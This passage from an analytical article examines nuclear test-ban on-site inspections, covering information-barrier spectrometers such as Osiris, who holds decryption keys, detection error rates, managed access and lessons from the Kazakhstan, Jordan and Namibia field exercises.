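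They also called for filtered power and radio shielding, presumably because electronic equipment can leak data through its power cable or as radio waves. Both sides would inspect the instrument and could put their own seals on it. They called the design a "transparent black-box" because both sides would know how it worked and agree on what information it could release.

Osiris keeps the spectrum but encrypts it:

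1. The software calculates a hash, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the spectrum.
2. It encrypts the spectrum with a random 128-bit key.
3. It protects that key with a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it.
4. The matching private key can later recover the random key and open the spectrum, and the software then checks the hash again.

The private key stays on a "supervisory computer" that does not travel with the instrument. Only the public key goes to the field laptop, on a USB stick, so someone who stole the laptop after a measurement should not be able to read the saved spectra.

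Caffrey and colleagues tested this by trying to open encrypted files in several analysis programs, even after changing the file extensions. None of the programs could read the files, but the supervisory computer could decrypt them. This shows that the system works as designed, but it is weak evidence of security against an intelligence agency, which would be more likely to try to obtain the private key.

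### What a later dispute would need

Kreek and colleagues wanted the data to be as incontrovertible as possible, but their rule to erase the spectrum would destroy the best evidence for answering a challenge. Suppose Osiris reports barium-140, and the host says the peak at 537 keV came from something else. If the instrument had erased the spectrum, the code on the printed report would show that nobody had changed the report, but not that the analysis was right. Inspectors could count the sample again, but much of the barium might have decayed by then. If they had measured the ground from a tripod, there might be no sample to count.

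With the full spectrum, experts could look for barium-140's other line at 162.7 keV and check whether both lines gave the same activity. A sample report in *Initial recommendations*, for example, treats barium-140 and lanthanum-140 together and lists more than 20 of their lines, and the activities calculated from the lines at 162.6, 537.3 and 1,595.9 keV agree within 2 per cent. Including such a list in the permanent record would settle many disputes even if the instrument erased the spectrum.

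Besides the spectrum, the experts would need the energy calibration, the counting time, the detector's efficiency and the software version, all of which the Osiris summary file records or identifies. They would also want the calibration spectrum, in case the host claimed that the detector had drifted.

They would also need proof that the file came from that detector on that day. The hash alone is not enough, because anyone with the public key could encrypt an invented spectrum with a matching hash. A detector with its own secret signing key would help. It would be cheaper for the host and the inspectors to hash the encrypted file as soon as a measurement ends, write the hash down and both sign the page. Neither could later replace the file without the other noticing.

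The host still has a good reason to prefer erasure. An encrypted spectrum is safe only while the private key stays secret and nobody breaks the encryption, and a weapons programme may need to keep its secrets for decades. Osiris protects its keys with RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2009) noted that a host might especially want to protect information about its past nuclear tests.

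### Who should hold the key

Keeping the private key out of the field does not settle who should own the supervisory computer. There are at least four possibilities.

| Who holds the key | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Nobody else can read its secrets | It can refuse to open a file that would prove a violation |
| The Technical Secretariat | Inspectors can always recover the evidence | The host has to trust the Secretariat's staff and security for decades |
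| The host and the Secretariat, with one share each | Neither can open a file alone | The host can still refuse |
| The host, the Secretariat and a neutral state, with any two shares enough | The host cannot block access alone | The other two can open a file without the host |

The last two arrangements use secret sharing, a technique that splits a key into shares so that one share reveals nothing about the key. In a dispute, it would be best to let any two of the three holders open a file, because the host could not suppress the evidence and the Secretariat could not read it alone. A nuclear-armed host might still reject this, since it would have to trust the other two never to work together against it. Splitting the key into two shares would then be a reasonable fallback. If the host refused to use its share, the inspectors could report the refusal to the Council, as they would if it denied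 them access to a building.

The two sides could decrypt the file without showing it to anyone. They could do this on a computer that both had inspected, run an agreed analysis and release only the answer to the disputed question, such as whether there was a peak at 162.7 keV. The host would then reveal a little more than Osiris originally displayed, but much less than the whole spectrum.

The parties could also agree to destroy the private key once the Council had finished with the case. Setting a fixed date instead would be risky, because the inspection report has no deadline and a host could try to delay until the evidence was gone. Destroying every copy of the key would make all copies of the encrypted spectra unreadable until someone broke the encryption, so nobody would have to track down the files.

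## What restriction costs in detection

A restricted spectrometer can miss a relevant isotope that is in the sample (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). An ordinary spectrometer makes both mistakes too, so the effect of restriction on detection is the number of extra mistakes. Kreek's *Measurement restrictions* says that the results should be as accurate as possible, but the analysis has to stay within the purpose of the inspection.

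Each mistake has its own rate:

miss rate = relevant isotopes missed / relevant isotopes present

false positive rate = relevant isotopes wrongly reported / relevant isotopes absent

Restriction causes false positives mainly by removing alternative identifications. If the instrument's library contains only the listed isotopes, it may misidentify a peak from something else as the nearest isotope on the list. A window system can also discard the other gamma lines that would have exposed the mistake. False negatives can arise when a peak drifts out of its window, or when no analyst has access to the spectrum to notice a faint bump and decide to count for longer.

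### Caesium taken for iodine

At the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, the CTBTO had handheld sodium iodide detectors with a "limited nuclide identification" setting that users could switch on to restrict the results. Warren and Milbrath (2017), in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Information Barrier Testing*, report that this approach led detectors to identify caesium-137 as iodine-132.

The main peaks of the two isotopes are only 6 keV apart, far too close for sodium iodide to separate. But iodine-132 has other strong lines. For every 100 gamma rays at 667.7 keV, it emits about 77 at 772.7 keV, more than 100 keV from the caesium peak. Even with a sodium iodide detector, an inspector should be able to tell if that second peak is missing.

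In a real inspection, mistaking caesium-137 for iodine-132 would have made old fallout look like evidence of fission within the past few weeks. Caesium-137 is in soil all over the world because of the atmospheric tests of the 1950s and 1960s.

One likely explanation is that the restricted library did not contain caesium-137. The isotope is on the 2012 list, but states had not agreed on a list in 2008. Without caesium-137 in the library, iodine-132 would have been the closest match. Warren and Milbrath do say that restricted detectors had trouble because the list left out common background and calibration sources. They blame the suppliers' "rather incomplete attempts" at information barriers and want a more detailed study before anyone draws conclusions. The CTBTO's restricted germanium detector also had problems at the exercise, so better resolution was not enough to prevent them.

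A germanium detector makes the same mistake when its energy calibration is 0.9 per cent too high, because the caesium peak then appears at

661.66 × 1.009 = 667.6 keV

which is about 0.1 keV from iodine-132's line.

This error would move the natural potassium peak from 1,461 to 1,474 keV, so inspectors could catch the error without seeing the rest of the spectrum, as long as the instrument displayed that peak's energy.

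Caesium's peak would have to move by 6 keV to pass for iodine's, and ordinary drift in Osiris is unlikely to be that large. In 2015 its automatic routine calibrated the energy scale to within 0.012 per cent in 100 seconds. Caffrey and colleagues then left spectrometers outdoors for about a month, in winter in Idaho and in summer in Washington State, and the calibration stayed within 0.113 keV. In a test chamber that ranged from −12 to 50 °C, the peaks typically moved by less than 0.21 keV. A more realistic danger is that a user loads the wrong calibration file.

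### Spectra of explosions nobody measured

Testing a restricted instrument properly requires spectra from nuclear explosions, but hardly any suitable ones exist. Germanium detectors had not been invented when the United States and most other testing states stopped atmospheric tests in 1963, and Caffrey and colleagues knew of no high-resolution spectra from nuclear tests. Livermore and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory therefore made synthetic spectra, using real measurements where they could.

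| Scenario | Complies with the treaty? | What Pacific Northwest put in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion with a strong release, weeks later | No | Nearly all the radioactivity of a plutonium explosion after a month |
| Explosion with a limited release, weeks later | No | Some caesium and iodine, and traces of a few other elements |
| Explosion with a limited release, a year later | No | The same mixture after a year's decay |
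| Explosion that released only gas | No | Caesium-137 and a trace of iodine-131 |
| Old test site | Yes | Isotopes that neutrons made in the soil, about 60 years later |
| Reactor accident, volatile elements only | Yes | A mixture based on soil samples from Fukushima |
| Reactor accident, core material released | Yes | A mixture based on an air filter from the time of Chernobyl |
| Reprocessing waste | Yes | Fission products from reactor fuel after three years |

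An explosion that releases only gas is hard to detect. A single false negative for the trace of iodine-131 would hide it, because the sample would then show only caesium-137 and look like ordinary fallout.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated a one-hour count of 300 grams of soil inside a lead shield. It made ten spectra for each of eight scenarios, 80 in all, with the signal ranging from a thousandth of the soil's natural background to a thousand times that background. The background included potassium, thorium, uranium and a little caesium-137 from old fallout.

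The Idaho reports give different totals for the synthetic spectra. The 2015 report gives both 100 and 130 in nine scenarios, the 2018 report gives 100 in eight, and the 2019 report gives 100 in nine. The ninth scenario is waste from making medical and industrial isotopes. The 80 spectra are probably Pacific Northwest's share of a larger set, with Livermore supplying the rest, but Warren and Milbrath describe 80 as the total. The published Osiris scores come from 107 spectra, which is consistent with 100 synthetic spectra plus seven that Idaho measured from reactor fuel.

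The simulation traced gamma rays through the soil and into the germanium, then blurred the results to match a real detector. It did not model the detector's electronics, so these spectra cannot show what happens when a detector drifts or when very strong radiation overloads it.

### Osiris against a human expert

Idaho analysed each spectrum twice. An experienced spectroscopist used an interactive program called Gauss XI, Osiris worked automatically, and a third program compared the results. Caffrey and colleagues reported these scores in 2015:

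| Type of isotope | Found by both, as a share of the expert's finds | Missed by Osiris | Reported by Osiris when the expert found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 relevant isotopes | 98.1% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Other fission products | 86.5% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Other radioisotopes | 95.0% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| Natural background | 83.5% | 16.5% | 10.3% |

The first row is the basis for Idaho's claim that Osiris identifies relevant isotopes correctly at the 95 per cent level or better. The weaker results in the other rows matter too, even though inspectors would never see most of those isotopes. Osiris has to recognise antimony-125, for example, to avoid misidentifying it as iodine-132.

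A false positive rate of 3.8 per cent sounds low, but the instrument checks for 17 isotopes every time. If the errors were independent and the rate applied to each isotope, the chance of at least one false positive in a completely clean sample would be

1 − 0.962¹⁷ ≈ 0.48

An inspection team that measured 100 clean samples would then get a false alarm in nearly half of them. The real figure is probably lower. Osiris's threshold is three times the uncertainty in the background, and random noise alone should exceed it only about once in 700 tries, so most of the 3.8 per cent must have another cause. In some cases Osiris may have been right and the expert wrong.

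The test treated the expert's answer as the truth, so it could not detect the expert's errors. The laboratories that made the synthetic spectra knew what they contained, so Idaho could have scored both Osiris and the expert against the known contents. The expert's program also used the same peak-finding and peak-fitting code as Osiris. If that code overlooked a faint peak, both analyses would probably miss it, and the miss would be scored as a correct negative.

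Idaho also gave Osiris the energy calibrations from the expert's analysis. This was a reasonable way to test the peak analysis on its own, but it meant that the 0.9 per cent error could not occur.

The scores also seem to count gamma lines rather than isotopes, which overstates some mistakes. In the published example, the comparison program assigned a peak at 563 keV to natural actinium-228 and counted the caesium-134 line at that energy as missed. Osiris had found three other caesium-134 lines in the same part of the spectrum, so an inspector would still have learned that the isotope was present.

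In 2015, a project review committee suggested that Idaho repeat the comparison with a commercial program, and the manufacturer, ORTEC, later asked for the same. Idaho used ORTEC's GammaVision, which displays the full spectrum. For isotopes that both programs found in the 100 synthetic spectra, the average ratio of Osiris's peak areas to GammaVision's was 0.969 ± 0.077. For the reactor fuel, which had much stronger peaks, it was 0.995.

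Osiris found the same number of relevant isotopes as GammaVision in 57 spectra, more in 38 and fewer in 5. In three of those five, it missed rhodium-106. Caffrey and colleagues conclude that Osiris is slightly more sensitive. This is plausible, but an extra detection is an advantage only if the isotope was present, and Idaho again compared the two programs with each other instead of with the recipes.

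Still, the comparison is good evidence that hiding the spectrum does not by itself make the software worse at measuring peaks. Osiris analyses the same data as an ordinary program. However, inspectors lose the chance to correct the software's analysis, which matters most for weak signals.

### A reactor that could look like a bomb

Spectrum 23 of the 100 simulates an accident like Chernobyl. Osiris found 13 relevant isotopes in it and GammaVision found 8. Osiris measured 175 counts in caesium-134's main peak and 334 in caesium-137's. Corrected for the detector's efficiency, these counts give a caesium-134 to caesium-137 activity ratio of roughly 0.4, which points clearly to a reactor.

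If the sample had been four times weaker, the caesium-134 peak would have had about 44 counts, or 2.7 times its uncertainty, which is just below the threshold of 3. The caesium-137 peak would have had about 83 counts, or 3.9 times its uncertainty. Osiris would probably have reported caesium-137 and plenty of iodine-131, but no caesium-134. Inspectors would expect that result from a nuclear explosion, so the false negative for caesium-134 would have made an innocent host look guilty.

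Inspectors who could see the peak areas would avoid this mistake. They would notice that 44 ± 16 counts is compatible with a reactor's caesium ratio, and they would count for longer. If a peak is real, its size relative to its uncertainty grows with the square root of the counting time:

new significance = old significance × √(new time / old time)

Reaching 3 takes about a quarter more time than reaching 2.7, and reaching 5 takes about 3.4 times as long. Osiris displays the areas and uncertainties, so inspectors could calculate this. An instrument that gave only yes-or-no answers would show "no" for caesium-134, with no sign that the result was close. In this case, withholding amounts would impair detection more than hiding the spectrum.

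### Osiris outside the laboratory

Some of the later tests could be checked against known values. For almost a year, Idaho measured a commercial fission-product source nearly every day and compared the results with the decay that physics predicts. The six isotopes it plotted closely followed the predicted decay, even as their activities fell by a factor of a thousand. Two Osiris detectors also measured a caesium-137 source of 23.09 kilobecquerels at ten distances, and their average results were 22.89 and 23.81 kilobecquerels. Errors of about 3 per cent or less are small enough for the isotope ratios used to distinguish a bomb from a reactor.

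In March 2017 the team took two instruments to the former Nevada Test Site. They worked in two areas that still had measurable radioactivity from old nuclear tests, with a background 15 times as high in one as in the other. The team placed a six-month-old source one metre below the detector, and Osiris identified zirconium-95 and niobium-95 from it in both areas. Any zirconium-95 from the old tests had decayed away long before.

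The test shows that Osiris could recognise fresher fission products despite old fallout, but not how faint a signal it could have found. Suppose the background under a peak is 400 counts. Its uncertainty is √400, or 20, so the peak needs 60 counts to pass the threshold. If the background is 15 times higher, the uncertainty is about 77 and the peak needs about 232 counts. An isotope must then be nearly four times as active to show up in the same time. An unrestricted detector would have the same problem, but its users could see the cause.

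Another planned test would have been more useful for inspections near weapons plants. In 2015 Caffrey and colleagues planned to place uranium-235 and plutonium-239 sources near the detector occasionally, to check that Osiris hid them and that they did not disturb its results for fission products. The field tests described in the 2018 and 2019 reports do not include this. One laboratory spectrum did show a line from uranium-238's decay, and Osiris still identified 14 of the 17 relevant isotopes, but the test source held only a trace of uranium, far less than a store of it would.

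### Soreq's windows against full spectra

Soreq's window system was easier to compare with an unrestricted one. Aviv reported in 2017 that Soreq had analysed each of more than 400 measured and simulated spectra twice with the same commercial software, first whole and then with everything outside the windows removed. The spectra covered explosions near the ground and underground, a reactor accident and nuclear waste, at ages from one day to two years.

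Soreq set its pass marks in advance.

| What Soreq compared | Pass mark | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the peaks inside the windows | No peak lost | 100% |
| Naming the isotope | More than 95% the same | 100% |
| Width of the peak | Less than 15% different | 99.9% |
| Area of the peak | Less than 5% different | 99.8–100% |
| Smallest detectable activity | Less than 5% different | 100% |

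These results answer the worry that windows would remove too much of the background for the software to measure a peak. Warren and Milbrath wrote in December 2017 that nobody had tested how effective windows were, but Aviv had presented these results six months earlier.

The result for naming isotopes is weaker than it looks. Soreq counted only differences between the two analyses, so a spectrum passed even if the software gave the same wrong name with and without windows. The test therefore measures only the extra errors that windows cause in one program, not how often a human analyst with the whole spectrum would have done better than both analyses.

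To study that problem, Soreq searched nuclear databases for isotopes that could be mistaken for the relevant ones. For each of 40 gamma lines from relevant isotopes, it looked for other isotopes with a line within 2 keV, counting only those with a half-life of more than 12 hours that produced the gamma ray in more than 0.05 per cent of decays. It found 770 possible overlaps, or about 19 per line.

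Most of these overlaps are unlikely to cause trouble, because 520 of them involve isotopes that inspectors would hardly ever encounter, such as terbium-151 and hafnium-171. Another 180 involve fission products or other isotopes that neutrons create, 66 involve natural isotopes, and 4 are between two isotopes on the list.

Aviv judged that standard methods could resolve more than 95 per cent of the 770 cases, although the study was still in progress. Inspectors could look at another line of the same isotope, subtract the natural background or measure again later to see how quickly the peak shrinks. Measuring again works well for short-lived isotopes such as iodine-131, but it would not help distinguish caesium-134 from antimony-125, since both last for years.

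Five per cent of 770 is still 38 overlaps, and the count does not show how often they would occur. Near an enrichment plant, one overlap with uranium could cause more trouble than 500 with rare isotopes. Neodymium-147's 91 keV line alone has 30 possible interferences, including two from uranium.

### Why a cheaper detector would cost more

A host might propose a simpler restriction that allows only low-resolution detectors, since these reveal less about uranium and plutonium. Burnett and colleagues tested how this would affect detection by simulating four detectors and the debris of a nuclear explosion after one week and after one year. At both times, only the high-resolution germanium detector could distinguish the isotopes.

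Typical peak widths help to explain the result.

| Detector | Typical width of a peak near 662 keV | Can it separate two lines 6 keV apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium | 1–2 keV | Yes |
| Cadmium zinc telluride | Roughly 5–15 keV | Partly, at best |
| Lanthanum bromide | About 20 keV | No |
| Sodium iodide | About 45 keV | No |

Software cannot fully recover detail that a detector never recorded. Inspectors therefore lose much less detection ability with a germanium detector and a good filter than with an unfiltered sodium iodide detector. But the germanium detector reveals more if its filter fails, so the host has to trust the filter.

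### What the tests leave out

The developers ran nearly all these tests on their own systems, with some outside help. ORTEC and the review committee asked for the comparison with GammaVision, and Livermore and Pacific Northwest supplied the synthetic spectra. But ORTEC makes the Osiris detector and has a licence to sell the system, and the two laboratories were partners in the project. The evidence from the 2014 exercise in Jordan is weaker still. Caffrey and colleagues write that the spectrometer performed well there, but their source is a private message from Brian Milbrath, who attended as an observer and also worked on Osiris.

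The tests also assumed an honest host. Nobody put a strong source next to the detector to raise the background, or added an isotope chosen to imitate or mask a relevant one. Soreq counted random interference, which is a poor guide to what a government could do on purpose.

Nor is there an agreed standard for how sensitive the instruments must be. *On-Site Inspection Capabilities* (2017) notes that a detection threshold may be difficult to meet in every scenario. Its simulations used month-old plutonium fission products and included only the relevant isotopes, so real samples would be harder to analyse. Without a threshold, a tester can say that Osiris agreed with an expert 98 per cent of the time, but not whether either could have detected the smallest amount of barium-140 that matters.

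The latest of these results for Osiris are from 2019, and the CTBTO has kept working on its equipment since then. The poster *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* describes portable scanners for the first surveys, which use scintillation, as sodium iodide detectors do, and electrically cooled germanium detectors that can be ready within 24 hours of deployment. After exercises in 2023 and 2024, the CTBTO made the equipment sturdier, updated its procedures and wrote field guides. The poster calls all the radionuclide techniques ready for use, but it does not mention a restricted mode or an error rate for one. Good results with an ordinary germanium detector would be weak evidence of how the same detector performs behind a filter.

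The 2026 exercise in Namibia was a chance to test whether natural uranium confuses a restricted detector. It took place in the Erongo Region, which has some of the world's largest uranium mines, so the local soil and rock could make the test realistic. According to Xinhua, the exercise was meant to test equipment as well as procedures, and external evaluators took part.

A convincing trial could be smaller than that exercise. A laboratory with no stake in any of the systems could prepare samples, keep their contents secret and have inspectors measure each one with and without restrictions. If a system produced no false positives in n clean samples, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that its true false-positive rate was below about 3/n. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 clean samples with no false positives. At an hour per sample, one detector running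 continuously could measure them all in less than two weeks.

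## Could a host use these protections to hide a test

The laboratory tests took for granted that the spectrometer would reach the sample. A host that had set off a nuclear explosion would have no need to fool the instrument if it could keep it away from the debris. The argument that a host could always do so runs as follows:

1. The host has the final say on access to any place in the inspection area.
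2. It can therefore close the spot where the explosion took place.
3. The evidence that would prove a nuclear explosion exists only at that spot.
4. Without that evidence, other states cannot conclude that the host broke the treaty.
5. A host that has tested can therefore always defeat an inspection.

American opponents of the treaty made a broader claim in 1999. A week before the Senate vote, Spring (1999) wrote in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty "is not verifiable". He pointed to the seismic monitoring system, so his objection was mainly about explosions that might never trigger an inspection. The Senate limited debate to 14 hours, according to the Congressional Record, which left little time to discuss the details of managed access. Six former defence secretaries opposed the treaty, and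 its supporters fell nearly 20 votes short of the 67 they needed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*.

The argument about access needs its own answer, because it would apply even if the seismic stations worked perfectly.

### Closing the right spot

The host makes the final decision on access and can close the ground above an explosion to inspectors. But each closed site is small enough that the inspectors can always work within about 1.1 kilometres of that spot. They also learn from the closure where to concentrate their instruments.

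A host may be able to keep inspectors out of an area without declaring it a restricted-access site. At the CTBTO's 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, the team playing the host put one area off limits from the first day because of unexploded ammunition, and banned flights over it. The host opened the area two weeks later, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The size limits on restricted-access sites did not apply because the host had not declared the area as one.

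In a real inspection, a two-week delay would be damaging because more than half of any barium-140 and about five-sixths of any xenon-133 would decay in that time. Inspectors would also find it hard to dispute a safety closure, because they can't easily check for unexploded shells themselves.

### What can get out of a closed site

An underground explosion leaves a cavity, and the damaged rock around it may keep cracking and collapsing for weeks. Seismometers outside the closed site can record the small tremors this causes. In Kazakhstan, the inspectors set up 28 small groups of seismometers. Their leader, Wang Jun, said these covered 80 to 90 per cent of the inspection area. At the edge of the area, the network located several blasts equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite, apparently set off by local people.

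Aftershocks show inspectors where to look, but they cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, and earthquakes have them too. Aftershocks may be more useful for testing the host's explanation, since a host that blames an earthquake should be able to point to the aftershocks such an earthquake would normally cause.

Radioactive gas is much better evidence, and a 1993 American experiment suggests how quickly it might escape. The experimenters set off about a kilotonne of chemical explosive 400 metres underground in Nevada, with tracer gases beside it. *Trace gas emissions on geological faults as indicators of underground nuclear testing* (Carrigan et al., 1996) reports that changes in air pressure drew the gases up through faults and cracks within weeks to a year. It predicts that inspectors could detect xenon-133 from a 1-kilotonne nuclear explosion in the same conditions after about 50 days,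 and argon-37 after about 80.

An inspection could last long enough to detect both gases. Suppose a state requests one a week after the explosion and the Council approves it four days later. The standard inspection would end on day 71, and the longest extension on day 141. The inspectors could find the xenon within the standard period, although less than 0.2 per cent of the gas would be left. They would need an extension to detect the argon, but about a fifth of it would remain.

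Sampling at the boundary may miss the gas, because gas follows cracks, which may all reach the surface inside the closed site. Such sampling works best where a fault crosses the boundary, and a host with good geologists would try to avoid such a place. North Korea's tests show how uncertain the escape of gas can be. A CTBTO station in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected xenon 55 days after the February 2013 test, but nobody reported any radioactive gas or dust from the May 2009 test. Inspectors on the ground would have been much closer, but they might still have found nothing.

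Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, expect inspectors to find signs of any underground test that was not fully contained. They think a geophysical survey could still find the cavity if the host had contained the explosion and removed its equipment, provided that satellite images or other information gave an accurate location. But inspectors have to do most of that survey near or above the cavity, where the host would have closed the ground to them. If they found a cavity, they would ideally then drill into it to collect radioactive samples.

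The US National Academies' technical review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), concluded that an inspection would be very likely to find evidence of an explosion larger than about 0.1 kilotonnes. This is a fifth of the size that the CTBTO's network can identify with confidence, so inspections could be useful for quite small tests. But the conclusion assumes that other states have already located the event precisely enough and that the host does not hinder the inspectors. It therefore does not apply if the host closes off the area containing the evidence.

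For a very small test, locating the site may be a bigger problem than gaining access, because full access would not help a team searching the wrong 1,000 square kilometres.

A host can make a test harder to locate by setting off the explosion in a large cavity. This weakens the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a 1-kilotonne test could look like one of about 14 tonnes. But the cavity for a 1-kilotonne test would have to be about 40 to 50 metres across, and the host would need to hide around 100,000 tonnes of excavated rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such muffled tests easier to detect.

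Inspectors would be unlikely to prove that a small explosion was nuclear if the host fully contained it under the middle of a closed site and refused all entry, so the sceptic is probably right about this one case.

### What other states can conclude without proof

The treaty does not require a state to have proof of that kind before reaching a conclusion. Coxhead and Jepsen expect member states to use their own data centres to help judge compliance. The states can also add satellite pictures and intelligence to what the inspectors report. In safeguards and chemical weapons inspections, by contrast, an international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance.

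How much a refusal should count against a host depends on how often an innocent host would refuse too. Bayes' rule puts this as

new odds = old odds × P(refusal if it tested) / P(refusal if it did not)

Suppose a government on the Council thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the host tested. A guilty host would certainly close the site, but an innocent one with a weapons plant there might close it half the time. The closure then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

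The host might also refuse every alternative, including gas samples that its own staff would collect while inspectors watched. If a guilty host would always do this and only one innocent host in 20 would, the odds of guilt rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases shows why the duty to offer alternatives matters so much. A host can protect its secrets without looking guilty if it offers something that a guilty host would be afraid to offer.

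A host that had carried out a test could try to offer inspectors only alternatives that wouldn't expose it, such as an escorted walk through a plant a kilometre from the explosion. This is another reason for inspectors to describe access disputes in detail.

Even a well-founded conclusion might not lead to punishment. The Executive Council can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto action there. They could do so however conclusive the finding was, so this weakness has little to do with managed access.

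The access rules still make concealment harder, though they cannot guarantee proof. To hide a test behind them, a violator needs a small explosion, well-sealed rock and a believable reason for closing that particular ground. It also has to clear away the equipment before inspectors arrive, perhaps within ten days of the explosion. It may not know for weeks whether it has succeeded, because the gas can take that long to appear. A government might accept this risk for a single test, but a programme that needed a series would face it each time.

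### Requests made in order to spy

The accusing state may be the dishonest one and could use an inspection to get instruments and an observer close to a rival's weapons plant, or just to embarrass the rival.

Coxhead and Jepsen think abusive inspection requests are unlikely because the accuser will usually need to cite an event that the monitoring network has recorded. Several stations in different countries would normally detect it, and each station signs its data electronically to guard against tampering. Requests for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are more likely to depend on one government's intelligence.

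This makes it hard to invent an event, but an accuser could wait for an earthquake near the site it wants to inspect. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, the CTBTO's data centre reports around 100 events a day that may need a closer look. If these were spread evenly over the Earth, one would fall within 50 kilometres of any given weapons plant about every two years, and the accuser could draw an inspection area that included both. Because earthquakes are not spread evenly, the wait might be a few weeks near an active fault or decades in a quiet region.

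The accuser would then have to persuade at least 30 Council members that what looked like an ordinary earthquake warranted an inspection. Article IV also forbids unfounded or abusive requests. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can make the accuser pay for the Technical Secretariat's preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

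These penalties are unlikely to deter a careful abuser. If the Council approves the request and the inspectors find nothing, the accuser can say it made an honest mistake, and the Council will find that hard to disprove. Harsher penalties would discourage honest requests too, especially from small states that could not be sure of their evidence.

According to the US analysis republished by the Federation of American Scientists, a host state may also reject anyone on the list of inspectors in advance without giving a reason, as long as enough acceptable people remain to form a team. Once it has been told of an inspection, it can no longer reject the inspectors named in the mandate, but it may still refuse the accuser's proposed observer within 12 hours of the Council's approval.

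Some fears of spying are out of date. Before the 2008 exercise, some states wanted to ban satellite navigation because it would let inspectors pinpoint sensitive sites. The inspectors used it throughout without trouble, and Arms Control Today noted that phones already had it and that good satellite images were on the internet. A host has more reason to worry about spectrometers, which, unlike satellites, can measure the enrichment of uranium inside a building.

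The protections against concealment partly conflict with those against abuse. Requiring 30 Council votes makes a spying mission less likely, but it helps a violator with many allies there. Managed access is more useful because it lets the Council approve a doubtful request without exposing everything the host owns.

### How the access rules worked in Kazakhstan

The CTBTO has tried out these rules in three large field exercises.

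| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 3 weeks | 5 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Search area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| People taking part | About 200 | Over 200 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Cost | About US$6 million | US$10.3 million | N$150 million |

The Kazakh exercise took place on the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, which represented a country called Arcania. In the script, seismic stations had recorded an event of magnitude 4.05 there on 22 August. Arcania said it was an earthquake. Its neighbour, Fiducia, reported more military activity near the site and said it had detected caesium-137 a few days after the event, according to Johnson (2008), a disarmament expert who watched the exercise.

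Forty inspectors had 23 days, including 17 of fieldwork, to search a 25-by-40-kilometre area with almost no roads. Kazakhstan limited fieldwork to six hours a day for safety. The inspectors found suspicious objects that the organisers had planted, such as a new concrete platform over a borehole, but could not tell whether the objects were connected. In their progress report, they therefore refused to rule out large parts of the area, which annoyed the Arcanians.

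The first long negotiation was about the area with the flight ban. *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) describes how the Arcanians eventually let the inspectors fly over it with gamma-ray equipment, but without cameras or binoculars. The two sides even discussed covering the helicopter's windows. Managed access worked fairly well here, because the inspectors got their radiation measurements and the host kept them from taking pictures.

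The second dispute nearly ended the inspection. When Arcania opened the area on 15 September, it declared a 2-by-2-kilometre restricted-access site inside it. John Walker, the British expert who led the Arcanian side, also restricted where the inspectors could go outside the site and which routes they could take. Wang accepted the restricted-access site but argued that the host had no right to add the other limits. Walker told him to "take it or leave it", and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day.

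That evening Wang spoke to the person playing the CTBTO's Director-General. Wang then offered Walker another flight with gamma-ray equipment as a compromise, this time over the closed site, and Walker accepted.

The flight was useful to the inspectors because about a quarter of caesium-137's main gamma rays would get through 150 metres of air without scattering, far more than would reach the edge of the site from its centre. Arcania also made a real concession, since a host may refuse any flight with a gamma spectrometer. But the flight could only reveal radioactive material on or near the surface, so the compromise would have suited Arcania very well if it had contained an explosion underground.

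*CTBTO Integrated Field Exercise* (Alaa Eldin, Ashimov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the script included no nuclear explosion, so the host that said "take it or leave it" had not conducted a test. This was only role play, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a stubborn host is guilty.

The real host, Kazakhstan, also imposed restrictions. Arms Control Today reported that the Kazakhs, possibly with backing from the Russians who used to run the test site, did not let the inspectors take soil samples. The inspectors could collect air samples but not analyse them, so the organisers had to make up the laboratory results. The refusal shows that a friendly government may refuse soil samples from an old test site even when nobody is accusing it of anything. It does not show how managed access would work, because Kazakhstan had no treaty duty to offer an alternative in an exercise.

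Wang said afterwards that his team would have found relevant radionuclides if there had been any. His confidence was hard to justify, because soil sampling was banned and restricted detectors had trouble with caesium.

The exercise also exposed gaps in the rules. The two sides argued over whether the host could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. It was also unclear whether inspectors who accidentally collected information outside their mandate should delete only that information or everything from the same trip. Working Group B had agreed a 174-page manual for the exercise, but the draft of the actual manual had reached 766 pages by 2005 and still had many open questions.

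### Jordan and Namibia

The script for the Jordanian exercise, unlike the one in Kazakhstan, contained a violation. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that Alaa Eldin and colleagues list, compared with 8 in Kazakhstan, and left out only drilling and resonance seismometry. Drilling was too expensive for either exercise, so no field exercise has yet tested the technique most likely to prove a well-contained explosion.

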